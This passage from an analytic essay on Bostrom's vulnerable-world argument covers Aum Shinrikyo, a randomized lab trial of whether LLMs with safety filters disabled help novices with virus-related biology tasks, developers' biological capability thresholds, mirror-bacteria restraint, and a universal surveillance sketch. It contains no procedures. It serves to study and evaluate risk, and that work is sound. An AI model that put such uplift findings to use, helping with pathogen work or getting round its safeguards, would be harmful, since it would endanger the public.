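Nobody has counted how many people are omnicidal, meaning they want to kill everyone. Aum's leaders fit Bostrom's broader "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for it. They were not strictly omnicidal, because they expected their own community to survive.

Few attempts are known. Bleek, writing soon after the 2011 study appeared, knew of only two non-state efforts to make and spread airborne biological weapons or anthrax: Aum's, and the anthrax letters posted to American politicians and journalists in 2001. Al-Qaeda also sought biological and nuclear weapons. The Norwegian terrorist Anders Behring Breivik recommended biological weapons in his manifesto, but no evidence emerged that he had obtained any. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that, after Aum's attacks, several senior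 public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. In that time, no terrorist attack with these weapons killed people on the scale they had predicted. Specialists still debate whether the American preoccupation with Aum led officials to underrate more conventional terrorism before 11 September 2001.

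Aum's numbers give a rough estimate of the residual. A dozen insiders in a country of about 125 million people is one in 10 million, which would mean about 800 such people in the world today. But Japan is the country with the worst known case, so its rate is probably higher than the world's. Dividing the same dozen by the world population of 1995 gives a rate of about one in 475 million, or 17 people today. Both rates are far below the one in a million that Bostrom finds plausible.

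They are also probably too low. They include only people who acted when mass killing was difficult, whereas Bostrom's residual consists of those who would act if it were easy. Failed attempts can go unnoticed too. If Aum had given up after its 1990 sprayings, it might not appear in any list of biological attacks.

Some critics of universal surveillance base an argument on this rarity. They divide the people who might cause a catastrophe into those who want it as a means to some other goal, with whom governments might negotiate, and those who want it for its own sake. The second group is much smaller, so they argue that it is likely to be worse connected and less capable. Aum is evidence against the claim about connections, because it had an apocalyptic creed and still attracted thousands of members, a great deal of money and several trained scientists. It fits the claim about capability rather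 well. The objection is strongest for weapons that require skill and organization, and much weaker if a single untrained person could kill millions.

### What halving the residual would achieve

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of Type-1 risk. The figure is 5 per cent if the number of attackers needed is about equally likely to fall in any of the six orders of magnitude below the number available, and 10 per cent if the range is three orders of magnitude.

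Halving the number of potential attackers from 8,000 to 4,000, for example, helps if the technology requires between 4,000 and 8,000 of them, but makes no difference if it requires 50. Six orders of magnitude contain about twenty doublings and three contain about ten, and halving the residual removes one doubling.

The same method gives the effect of larger cuts.

| Cut in the residual | Risk removed, three orders | Risk removed, six orders |
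|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 90% | 33% | 17% |
| 99% | 67% | 33% |

The result depends on the size of the residual. Any technology needs at least one attacker, so the number needed can fall six orders of magnitude below the size of the residual only if the residual contains at least a million people. If it contains 8,200, the number can fall 3.9 orders, and halving the residual removes about 8 per cent of the risk. If it contains 82, the number can fall 1.9 orders, and halving the residual removes about 16 per cent. Reducing the residual is therefore worth more if it is already small, as the record of attempts weakly suggests it is.

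The calculation also leaves out how soon an attacker would succeed, since it only estimates whether enough attackers exist. In Sotos's formula, halving the number of capable people doubles civilization's median remaining lifetime. In his example, a reduction from 30,000 people to 15,000 would raise it from 23 years to 46. Those extra years could matter a great deal if researchers were close to a vaccine or some other defence.

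Ćirković suspects that totalitarianism creates part of the residual, and argues that an investigator should ask which experiences and traits make someone a suspect. He proposes deradicalization as one remedy. He conjectures that people embittered by totalitarian rule may be easier to reach, because their opposition to it suggests that they retain some moral reasoning.

Aum fits Ćirković's account only in part. It grew up in a democracy and recruited people who found their careers or studies empty, so totalitarian government did not produce it. But Ćirković also counts totalitarian ideology as a cause, and life inside the sect resembled life under a totalitarian regime in many ways, including forced isolation from families, solitary confinement and death for at least one member who tried to leave. Nakagawa joined because he wanted to understand his own trances, and within two years he had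 helped to murder a family. So at least some of the residual consists of people changed by an organization, and breaking up the organization early would keep their number down. Bleek similarly argues for responding firmly to a group's first, lesser crimes. Aum's were the secret burning of a body and the murder of a member who knew about it, both of which were already illegal.

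## The laboratory trial of AI help for novices in biology

The first premise of the argument for an enforcer is that some attainable technology would let a few people devastate civilization. Biology is the field most often named in this debate. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed partly because it lacked practical laboratory skill. AI systems might now supply that skill, which would make the premise more plausible in biology.

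People often merge three claims about the danger: that AI helps experts somewhat, that it makes novices competent, and that one person could kill billions. Only the third describes a Type-1 vulnerability. Even if AI helped every expert and trained every novice, it would create such a vulnerability only if someone with those skills could make something that kills billions.

The best evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial in which 153 novices worked in a physical laboratory. About half had large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots), and the rest had only the internet. Earlier hands-on studies were short, had ten participants at most, or both.

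### How the trial worked

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI. A statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 could use the internet, but the organisers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries.

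Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff taught them only safety. For each task, participants received a goal and had to work out the procedure and choose the materials themselves.

The five tasks modelled parts of the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. The organisers treated the middle three as the core and registered in advance that their main measure would be the share of participants who completed all three.

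The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The team lowered the pass mark for the virus task after the study ended, but before learning who had been in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the study. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

### What the participants achieved

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* sets out in plain language the results on single tasks, which mostly favour the AI group.

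| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The clearest gap was in keeping cells alive. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would still occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent cut-off. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 per cent of those with AI succeeded, against 63 per cent of those without it, and this gap met the cut-off. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. But keeping cells alive was one of several comparisons, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to look significant by chance.

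Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last step of DNA assembly. AI seems to have helped people start the tasks and get further in them, but it did not help more of them finish.

Because so few people finished, the researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore cut the success rate by about a quarter or multiply it by more than two and a half. The estimated probability of some benefit was about 86 per cent. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

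### What so small a trial can exclude

The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that AI had no effect. For the core tasks, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The internet group's rate was 6.6 per cent, so the interval is compatible with anything from AI cutting the rate to under 2 per cent to AI raising it to about 17 per cent. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI of mid-2025 did not make most novices competent within eight weeks, but poor evidence that it did not double the completion rate.

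Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from the 6.6 per cent seen without AI to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have only a 36 per cent chance of finding a significant effect. If AI tripled the odds, the chance would be 73 per cent. The organisers had planned for much higher completion rates, 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed separately had predicted 12 and 27 per cent.

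A trial like this measures an average, but a danger from lone attackers depends on unusual people. Suppose AI made one novice in 100 highly capable and did nothing for the rest. A group of 77 would have a 46 per cent chance of containing no such person, and even if it contained one, the extra success would hardly change the result. In the internet group, which had no AI, a few people were much better than the others. If success at assembling DNA and success at producing the virus were unrelated, only about 2 per cent of that group would have managed both, but at least 6.6 per cent did.

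The trial's design could also have biased the results in either direction. The work was easier than a real attempt because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to join the steps into a complete project. But participants couldn't study or consult AI outside the sessions, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. An organiser of the trial, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate what AI can do in real conditions.

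### Bad advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't easily put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because they could watch somebody do the work. Participants who used AI more did no better at keeping cells alive.

Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the transcripts and notebooks from the DNA task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the RAND Corporation. They found that only 29 people in the AI group had a plan that could have worked, of whom 12 (41 per cent) succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, which made lack of manual skill look like the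 main obstacle, but many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones.

If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 of the 77 (32 per cent) would have completed the task, compared with 18 per cent in the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who recognized good advice may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, it suggests that better models could have made a visible difference. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly worded questions better.

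AI helps novices far more when the whole task is on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study of eight sets of such tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a test of 322 questions about why virology experiments go wrong. Leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the parts they took, and novices with AI scored 28 per cent. The latest models alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent, so novices who had to ask the questions and judge the answers missed much of what the models could provide.

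The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has reported results that seem harder to reconcile with the trial. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus if they had AI than if they had only the internet. But someone with a feasible plan may still fail to carry it out, and many of Active Site's participants got a long way into a procedure without completing it. AISI also says its internal studies found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That finding conflicts more directly with the pessimistic reading of the trial, but internal studies are difficult to weigh against a trial with published methods.

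Some biologists think inexperience was never much protection against misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They also work for SecureBio, so their article and the reanalysis are not independent. The trial gives their argument some support, because more than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive, which the organisers had expected to be difficult.

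Automation might eventually make manual skill less important. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan molecular biology experiments and operate the instruments. People still built it, prepared its supplies and fixed some equipment failures. Turner notes that its designers have not shown that novices could use it for dangerous work.

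As of mid-November 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with that year's models. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, released that month, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks, but the test measures how well AI agents interpret experimental data, not what a person can do with their help. METR's author wants a new trial every six months. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which he considers affordable, but it took four people more than a year. The developers released four new frontier models while it was running.

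### What the developers say about their own models

AI companies have to decide how to release a model before anyone can run an eight-week trial with it, so they set capability thresholds and add safeguards when a model may have reached one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies a "High" level in biology to models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI first used this level for a released product, ChatGPT agent, in July 2025, calling the decision a precaution and saying it had no definitive evidence that the product could give such help. Anthropic and Google also strengthened their safeguards that year because, Hindustan Times reports, the companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background.

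This doesn't contradict the trial. When the evidence is limited, a trial can detect no help from AI while a company still can't rule out a dangerous level of it.

The two also differ in who counts as a "novice". OpenAI's definition and Anthropic's equivalent threshold, CB-1, concern people with a basic technical background, who may know much more than Active Site's participants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and notice wrong answers.

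Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, describes an earlier version of the threshold, which a model reaches if it significantly helps groups such as expert-backed teams make and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In June 2026 Anthropic treated its new model, Claude Mythos 5, as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not cross CB-2, calling this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic judged that a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, gave limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability to make such weapons, though the company was unsure.

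Anthropic is judging its own products here, and it can lose money if it finds that a threshold has been crossed. That makes its admission about well-resourced actors somewhat more believable than its finding that CB-2 has not been crossed. In the same summary, Anthropic cites METR's outside testing to support its conclusion about automated AI research, but it cites no outside testing for its conclusion about biology.

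The outside group MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's CB-2 finding for a later model, Mythos 5.1, and noted that, to its knowledge, Anthropic's newest automated test for the threshold dated from May 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated CB-2 threshold among the changes to company policy, so "not crossed" may not mean the same thing before and after the update.

Governments may soon be able to check more of this. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. The lab's findings about those two companies would be more convincing if it depended less on their money.

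### Help for experts

Experts need less help than novices to become dangerous, because they already know how to run an experiment and can recognize when a model is wrong. METR's author says trials with teams of experts are essential but will be much harder to run, since experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

Experience in ordinary science suggests that AI's benefit in the laboratory is still limited. The journalist Peter Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

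Anthropic's own investigations have also found possible misuse by trained people. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* describes five cases the company disclosed in September 2026, all involving working scientists. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that one scientist was preparing a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous, and that Anthropic found signs the work was for a military research body. Anthropic banned the accounts but said it could not assert that anyone intended harm, since the same research can lead to a vaccine.

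Anthropic added that its older models, including Claude Opus 4, could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research, but that its newer ones can. Active Site's participants had almost no experience and had used Opus 4. A trial with biology graduates and 2026 models could turn out very differently.

The enforcer argument depends heavily on who gets the help. A military institute or a well-funded group like Aum needs premises and suppliers that inspectors can find. Evidence that AI helps such organisations therefore supports closer oversight of laboratories and firmer agreements between states, rather than universal surveillance.

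### From a competent novice to billions of deaths

Even the participants who completed all the core tasks had made a harmless virus in somebody else's laboratory. To kill billions, they would also have needed a pathogen capable of it and the means to make and release it, and vaccines, masks and quarantines would have had to fail to contain it. No trial could ethically test all of these conditions.

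Crossing Anthropic's CB-2 threshold wouldn't show that a model had created a Type-1 vulnerability either. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. A weapon ten times as deadly would kill about 150 million people, far fewer than the 1.23 billion deaths in Bostrom's definition of devastation.

But suppose a suitable pathogen exists. In the earlier illustration with 1,640 teams of attackers, AI that multiplied each team's one-in-a-thousand chance of success by 1.4 would raise the probability of at least one success from 81 to about 90 per cent. With only 16 teams, the same help would raise it from 1.6 to 2.2 per cent. Uncertainty about how many people would try therefore matters much more than a modest benefit from AI, although the trial's estimate concerns single tasks and may not apply to a whole attack.

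AI would matter far more if it gave a real chance of success to a team that otherwise had none. Hong and colleagues could not detect such a change, because some of their novices could complete the tasks even without AI.

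## Mirror bacteria and protection without universal policing

Nobody can make mirror bacteria yet, and many scientists want to prevent anyone from ever making them. Research funders and some governments have begun to agree. Mirror bacteria are therefore a rare test of the argument's third premise, that secrecy, restraint, deterrence and defence cannot stop everyone who might use a devastating technology.

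### What mirror bacteria would be

Many molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. On its own, with suitable food, it would work exactly like its ordinary counterpart.

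The danger of mirror bacteria comes from their contact with other life. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and a reversed molecule fits poorly, like a left hand in a right-hand glove. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues (2024) argue that mirror bacteria would probably evade many of the defences of humans, animals and plants. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume them. Mirror bacteria could still find food, because plenty of nutrients have no handedness. The scientists could not rule out deadly infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. The worst case would far exceed Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

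Mirror bacteria could fall under two of Bostrom's types. The first would most likely come from a well-funded laboratory that misjudged the risk without meaning harm, which is a Type-0 vulnerability. DeMarco, in *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, reports an estimate that scientists could make one in 10 to 30 years for about half a billion dollars, far beyond the means of a lone fanatic. But two of the *Science* authors, writing for Think Global Health, warn that once any mirror bacterium existed, someone with moderate training could remove its built-in safeguards. The danger would then look much more like Type-1, so restraint has to work before anyone makes the first one.

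### How biologists changed their minds

In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects to the US National Science Foundation. They chose mirror bacteria, partly because the bacteria might produce drugs that last longer in the body. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that no immunologist attended. Chemists did not know how much progress biologists had made towards building cells from scratch, and biologists did not know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become. According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), the foundation then gave a group of researchers $4 million to work towards mirror cells.

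Chemists at Purdue University had pointed out in 1992 that normal life would be unable to attack mirror organisms, but few people took the danger seriously while the technology seemed remote. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began looking into the danger after the charity Open Philanthropy started funding his work on biological risks in 2019. In February 2022 he described his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman asked ecologists and immunologists, who could not reassure him either. A growing group of experts then tried and failed to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence.

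Some of the scientists who warned against mirror bacteria had been trying to build mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala, the first author of the *Science* article, had shared the 2019 grant. Scientists who argue against their own research have less reason to exaggerate its dangers, although they can still be mistaken.

This supports Ćirković's view that researchers can identify some dangerous technologies in advance. The scientists also avoided the dilemma faced by the imagined Szilard, since they could publish their warning at least a decade before anyone could build a mirror bacterium. But the full analysis came more than 30 years after the first warning, and it might have come much later without one charity and one worried biologist.

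### What funders and governments have done

Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal after a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025. They agreed that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risks. Conferences followed in Paris, Manchester and, in September 2026, Singapore. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation announced that it would not fund work leading to a mirror microbe. Ireland reports that the *Science* authors knew of nobody still trying to build one.

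Seven years after one federal agency paid scientists to work towards mirror cells, the U.S. government banned federal funding for creating them. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, and a footnote includes mirror organisms in this category. Applicants for federal funds must declare in writing whether their work falls into the category. Each year an independent body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that say the work falls outside it. Researchers whose work unexpectedly falls into the category must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours, and those who don't can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

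The policy covers only people and institutions that receive or seek federal money, and it does not restrict most purely computational research. According to another footnote, stopping everyone in the United States would require a new law. The gap is wider internationally. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by the hosts of the Singapore conference, notes that no binding global ban exists and that many restrictions do not apply to privately funded work.

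Scientists also disagree about how early to stop research that could lead to mirror bacteria. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that makes proteins in cells, could produce useful drugs but would also be a major step towards a mirror bacterium. Adamala thinks it is a natural place to stop. Others would allow it as long as nobody put it into a cell. Bostrom anticipated this kind of problem when he imagined that some of the balls in his urn were tied together, so that pulling one out would bring others with it.

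### The case against a ban

The main dissenter is Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror molecules. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, a comment in *Nature*, Zhu (2025) argues that mirror organisms are far beyond present science. His group needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. It has been working on a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and is still years from finishing. Nobody knows how to assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its natural parts, and a mirror cell would also need hundreds or thousands of reversed components.

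Zhu objects to limiting basic research over a distant possibility, since the same reasoning would justify restrictions throughout chemistry, physics and computer science. He does not defend creating dangerous organisms, but he proposes waiting to impose limits until someone assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell. Mirror cells would be much harder to build, so he argues there would still be time to regulate them.

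Zhu's evidence makes an imminent danger unlikely, but his checkpoint may be closer than it looked in 2025. The conference hosts report that researchers at the University of Minnesota have since assembled a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, that can copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It is not a mirror cell, nor is it alive in the usual sense. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) reject adjusting the rules as the science develops, because they see few reliable warning signs and no way to undo the first success. Zhu's plan depends on regulators recognizing the checkpoint and acting in time.

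Other critics doubt the biology behind the warning. Some sugars on microbes' surfaces already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and immune systems can recognize both. The biotechnologist Andy Ellington told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. The immunologist Timothy Hand was also sceptical at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after considering that chiral receptors must detect an invader before the body can produce many antibodies.

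Nobody has settled this disagreement by experiment. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the 300-page technical report behind the *Science* article. This uncertainty is a good reason to study the risk further, but it doesn't justify building a mirror bacterium to test it.

### Why this restraint may not carry over

So far the restraint has worked, in that scientists have given up a goal they found exciting. But nobody has yet had the ability to build a mirror bacterium and chosen not to, and for now holding back requires little sacrifice.

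The most obvious difference from other dangerous technologies is cost. Half a billion dollars limits the project to a few laboratories, which funders can influence and governments can find. If each of ten laboratories had a 1 per cent chance of going ahead anyway, the chance that at least one would do so is about 10 per cent. With 1,000 laboratories, it is more than 99.99 per cent. But BBC Science Focus quotes a March 2026 warning from the United Nations Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board that continued progress could reduce the cost of creating mirror life and widen the range of people who might attempt it.

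A profit motive would also make restraint harder, but companies have little reason to create mirror bacteria because they can already make mirror molecules for drugs chemically. NTI's *Risky Business* goes further and describes mirror life as having no practical benefit. The synthetic biologist John Glass is less confident that companies will stay away. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, he imagines a drug company promising to build mirror life and keep it safely contained.

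The 1975 conference on recombinant DNA, also at Asilomar, is a useful comparison because the technique was feasible and valuable. Geneticists accepted a pause while they worked out safety rules, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976. The research then continued and led to products such as genetically engineered insulin. The pause shows that scientists will delay valuable work, but not that they would give it up permanently.

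The hardest problem is a danger that arrives with little warning. Nearly three years passed between Esvelt's conversation with Relman and the *Science* article, and there was still at least a decade left to prepare. Nobody could organize conferences, persuade funders and negotiate a moratorium with only days or hours of warning, as Bostrom fears might happen.

The case of mirror bacteria therefore weakens premise 3 for technologies that are expensive, unprofitable and recognizable in advance, but leaves it largely intact for an invention like easy nukes.

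### Getting protection first

Differential technological development combines restraint with faster work on protection. Even if people eventually invent everything they can, the order matters, because a vulnerability lasts from when a weapon arrives until an affordable defence does. In Sotos's example with 30,000 capable people, a ten-year gap between weapon and defence would carry a 26 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a two-year gap about 6 per cent.

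Bostrom also suggests measures aimed at particular dangers, mostly in biology:

- checking the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories and monitoring their work
- requiring licences for amateur genetic engineering
- restricting access to some advanced instruments and information
- having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that customers do not need their own DNA synthesis machines
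- improving the technology for detecting disease outbreaks and secret weapons programmes

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related programme called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, including cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and more secure software. He especially favours tools that spread power widely. This preference is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's idea of confining DNA synthesis to a few companies, and it is almost the opposite of relying on a global enforcer.

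Jamie Bernardi and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). As more developers build powerful systems, it becomes harder to control who has them, so society also needs to reduce the harm from capabilities that have already spread. They distinguish between avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and remedying its effects. For an engineered virus, that might mean screening DNA orders, cleaning the air in buildings and treating people who still fall ill. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) expects export controls to delay the spread of AI but not necessarily contain it permanently. In the long run, he argues, governments will have to control whatever enables people to cause harm with AI models.

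### Monitoring purchases instead of people

Adamala and colleagues propose that governments consider monitoring purchases of mirror-image nucleosides and short mirror DNA strands, the building blocks of a mirror-image genome. Suppliers could check who was ordering them and why, and regulators could look for customers buying far more than their stated research required. Officials could then visit the laboratory or block the sale. The system would hold no information about most people, because they will never buy these materials.

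Monitoring is meant to help ensure that anyone who tried to build mirror bacteria would face several difficult, expensive and slow steps, though it would not make building them impossible. Each step gives officials another chance to notice, much as Aum Shinrikyo's need for land and equipment gave the Japanese police several chances. Monitoring would be much weaker against a government that supplied its own laboratories, and useless against a weapon made from household materials.

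Cleaning indoor air requires no monitoring of people. Suppose each person with an engineered virus would normally infect three others. If filters and ventilation cut transmission by 70 per cent, each would infect 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak would shrink. If each would normally infect ten, the same equipment would reduce the number to three, and the outbreak would keep growing. Filters and ventilation can therefore shrink outbreaks of some pathogens and only slow others, whether the source is a terrorist, a laboratory accident or nature.

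### Where attack keeps its advantage

Filters in buildings would not protect crops, forests or wild animals from mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues considered mirror antibiotics, resistant crops and mirror viruses that could infect the bacteria, and concluded that nobody could deploy them widely enough to stop the bacteria from spreading through the world's ecosystems. This case therefore supports slowing the dangerous technology, which is one half of differential development, but casts doubt on the other half, speeding up protective technologies. If restraint failed, protective technologies might save some people and places but probably not most of them.

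In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) generalizes this problem with the idea of a "recipe for ruin", a simple, cheap method that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Many such recipes would work only in certain circumstances, but some may be "dominant", meaning extremely hard to defend against no matter what other technologies people had. His far-fetched example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth, and his more plausible one is easily made machines that copy themselves out of control. He thinks people may have to suppress the branches of science that lead to dominant recipes.

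Nielsen expects someone to discover recipes for ruin eventually if research continues under existing institutions, though he presents this as his opinion. He shows why targeted protection might fail, but not how likely that is.

Bostrom raises the same difficulty for his own list of measures, which offer partial protection against a limited set of black balls and cannot cover a danger that nobody has thought of. Universal monitoring has the advantage that it might cover such a danger, but the case for watching everyone would then have to rest only on the dangers that targeted measures miss.

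Universal monitoring of individuals would not solve the problem of mirror bacteria either, because states are among those most likely to build them. Kalra and colleagues recommend that the United States seek mutual restraint with other scientific powers, especially China, and support it with openness, monitoring and verification. They also want the United States to renounce mirror life even if it suspects another country of working on it, because suspicion could start a race to develop it. Their plan requires more cooperation between governments than exists today, but not a global police force.

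### What would decide between the two views

Researchers could settle part of the disagreement about mirror bacteria without making any. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, wants experiments on whether immune systems recognize mirror molecules. He told Ireland that these should not be hard to do with a laboratory and funding. A strong response from immune cells would make defence look more promising and weaken the case for severe restrictions, while little response would make the case for restraint much stronger. Fady's own computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria.

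The record of restraint will also become more informative as the technology improves. If companies that could afford to build a profitable mirror organism declined to, or if regulators caught and stopped one that tried, that would be strong evidence for targeted protection. A secret project that got past purchase monitoring would be evidence against it.

The wider question requires evidence about many technologies. Historians could compare how much time passed between the first credible warning of a danger and the point when some group could cause it, and how often that group needed rare materials. Early warnings and rare materials would favour targeted measures. The strongest evidence for universal policing would be a particular technique that was cheap, used common materials and defeated every plausible defence, but nobody has publicly identified one.

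Biologists have studied mirror bacteria far more closely than most hypothetical threats, but recent work leaves open whether a defence against them is possible. Zhu suggests that mirror-image enzymes could one day find and break down mirror organisms in the environment. Adamala and colleagues doubt that any countermeasure could work on a global scale. Neither side has tested a defence in a living ecosystem, and a full test would require mirror bacteria, which both want to keep from causing harm.

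## Bostrom's sketch of universal machine monitoring

Targeted measures cannot stop a weapon that nobody has foreseen and that anyone could make from common materials. Bostrom therefore sketches a system that watches everybody all the time. He calls it the "High-tech Panopticon", which recalls Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could watch every inmate. The sketch is one paragraph long, and he says its details are only illustrative, but it is specific enough to estimate what the system would cost, how well it would have to work and how many innocent people it would trouble.

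### How the system would work

In Bostrom's sketch, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer is doing in real time from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the software relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex staffed day and night.

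There, a "freedom officer" watches and listens, then chooses a response. The mildest is to speak to the wearer over an audio link and ask for an explanation or a better view. The officer can also send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Police may arrest a wearer who ignores repeated warnings.

People may take the tag off only where other sensors do the same job, as they do in most buildings and vehicles. Encryption would not hide people's messages, because the cameras would see what they typed and what their screens showed. To protect privacy, the software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. Software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

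Bostrom's notes suggest that glasses could replace the necklace and offer the wearer other benefits. Members of the public could also do some of the reviewing. The software would send an anonymized clip to 100 random citizens, and if at least ten voted for an investigation, the authorities would receive the identifiable version. In a partial version of the scheme, only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear tags, as an alternative to locking them up. That would be much cheaper, but nobody would watch people who weren't on the list. If one attacker in 1,000 were missing from the list, about eight of the 8,200 potential attackers in the earlier illustration would go unwatched.

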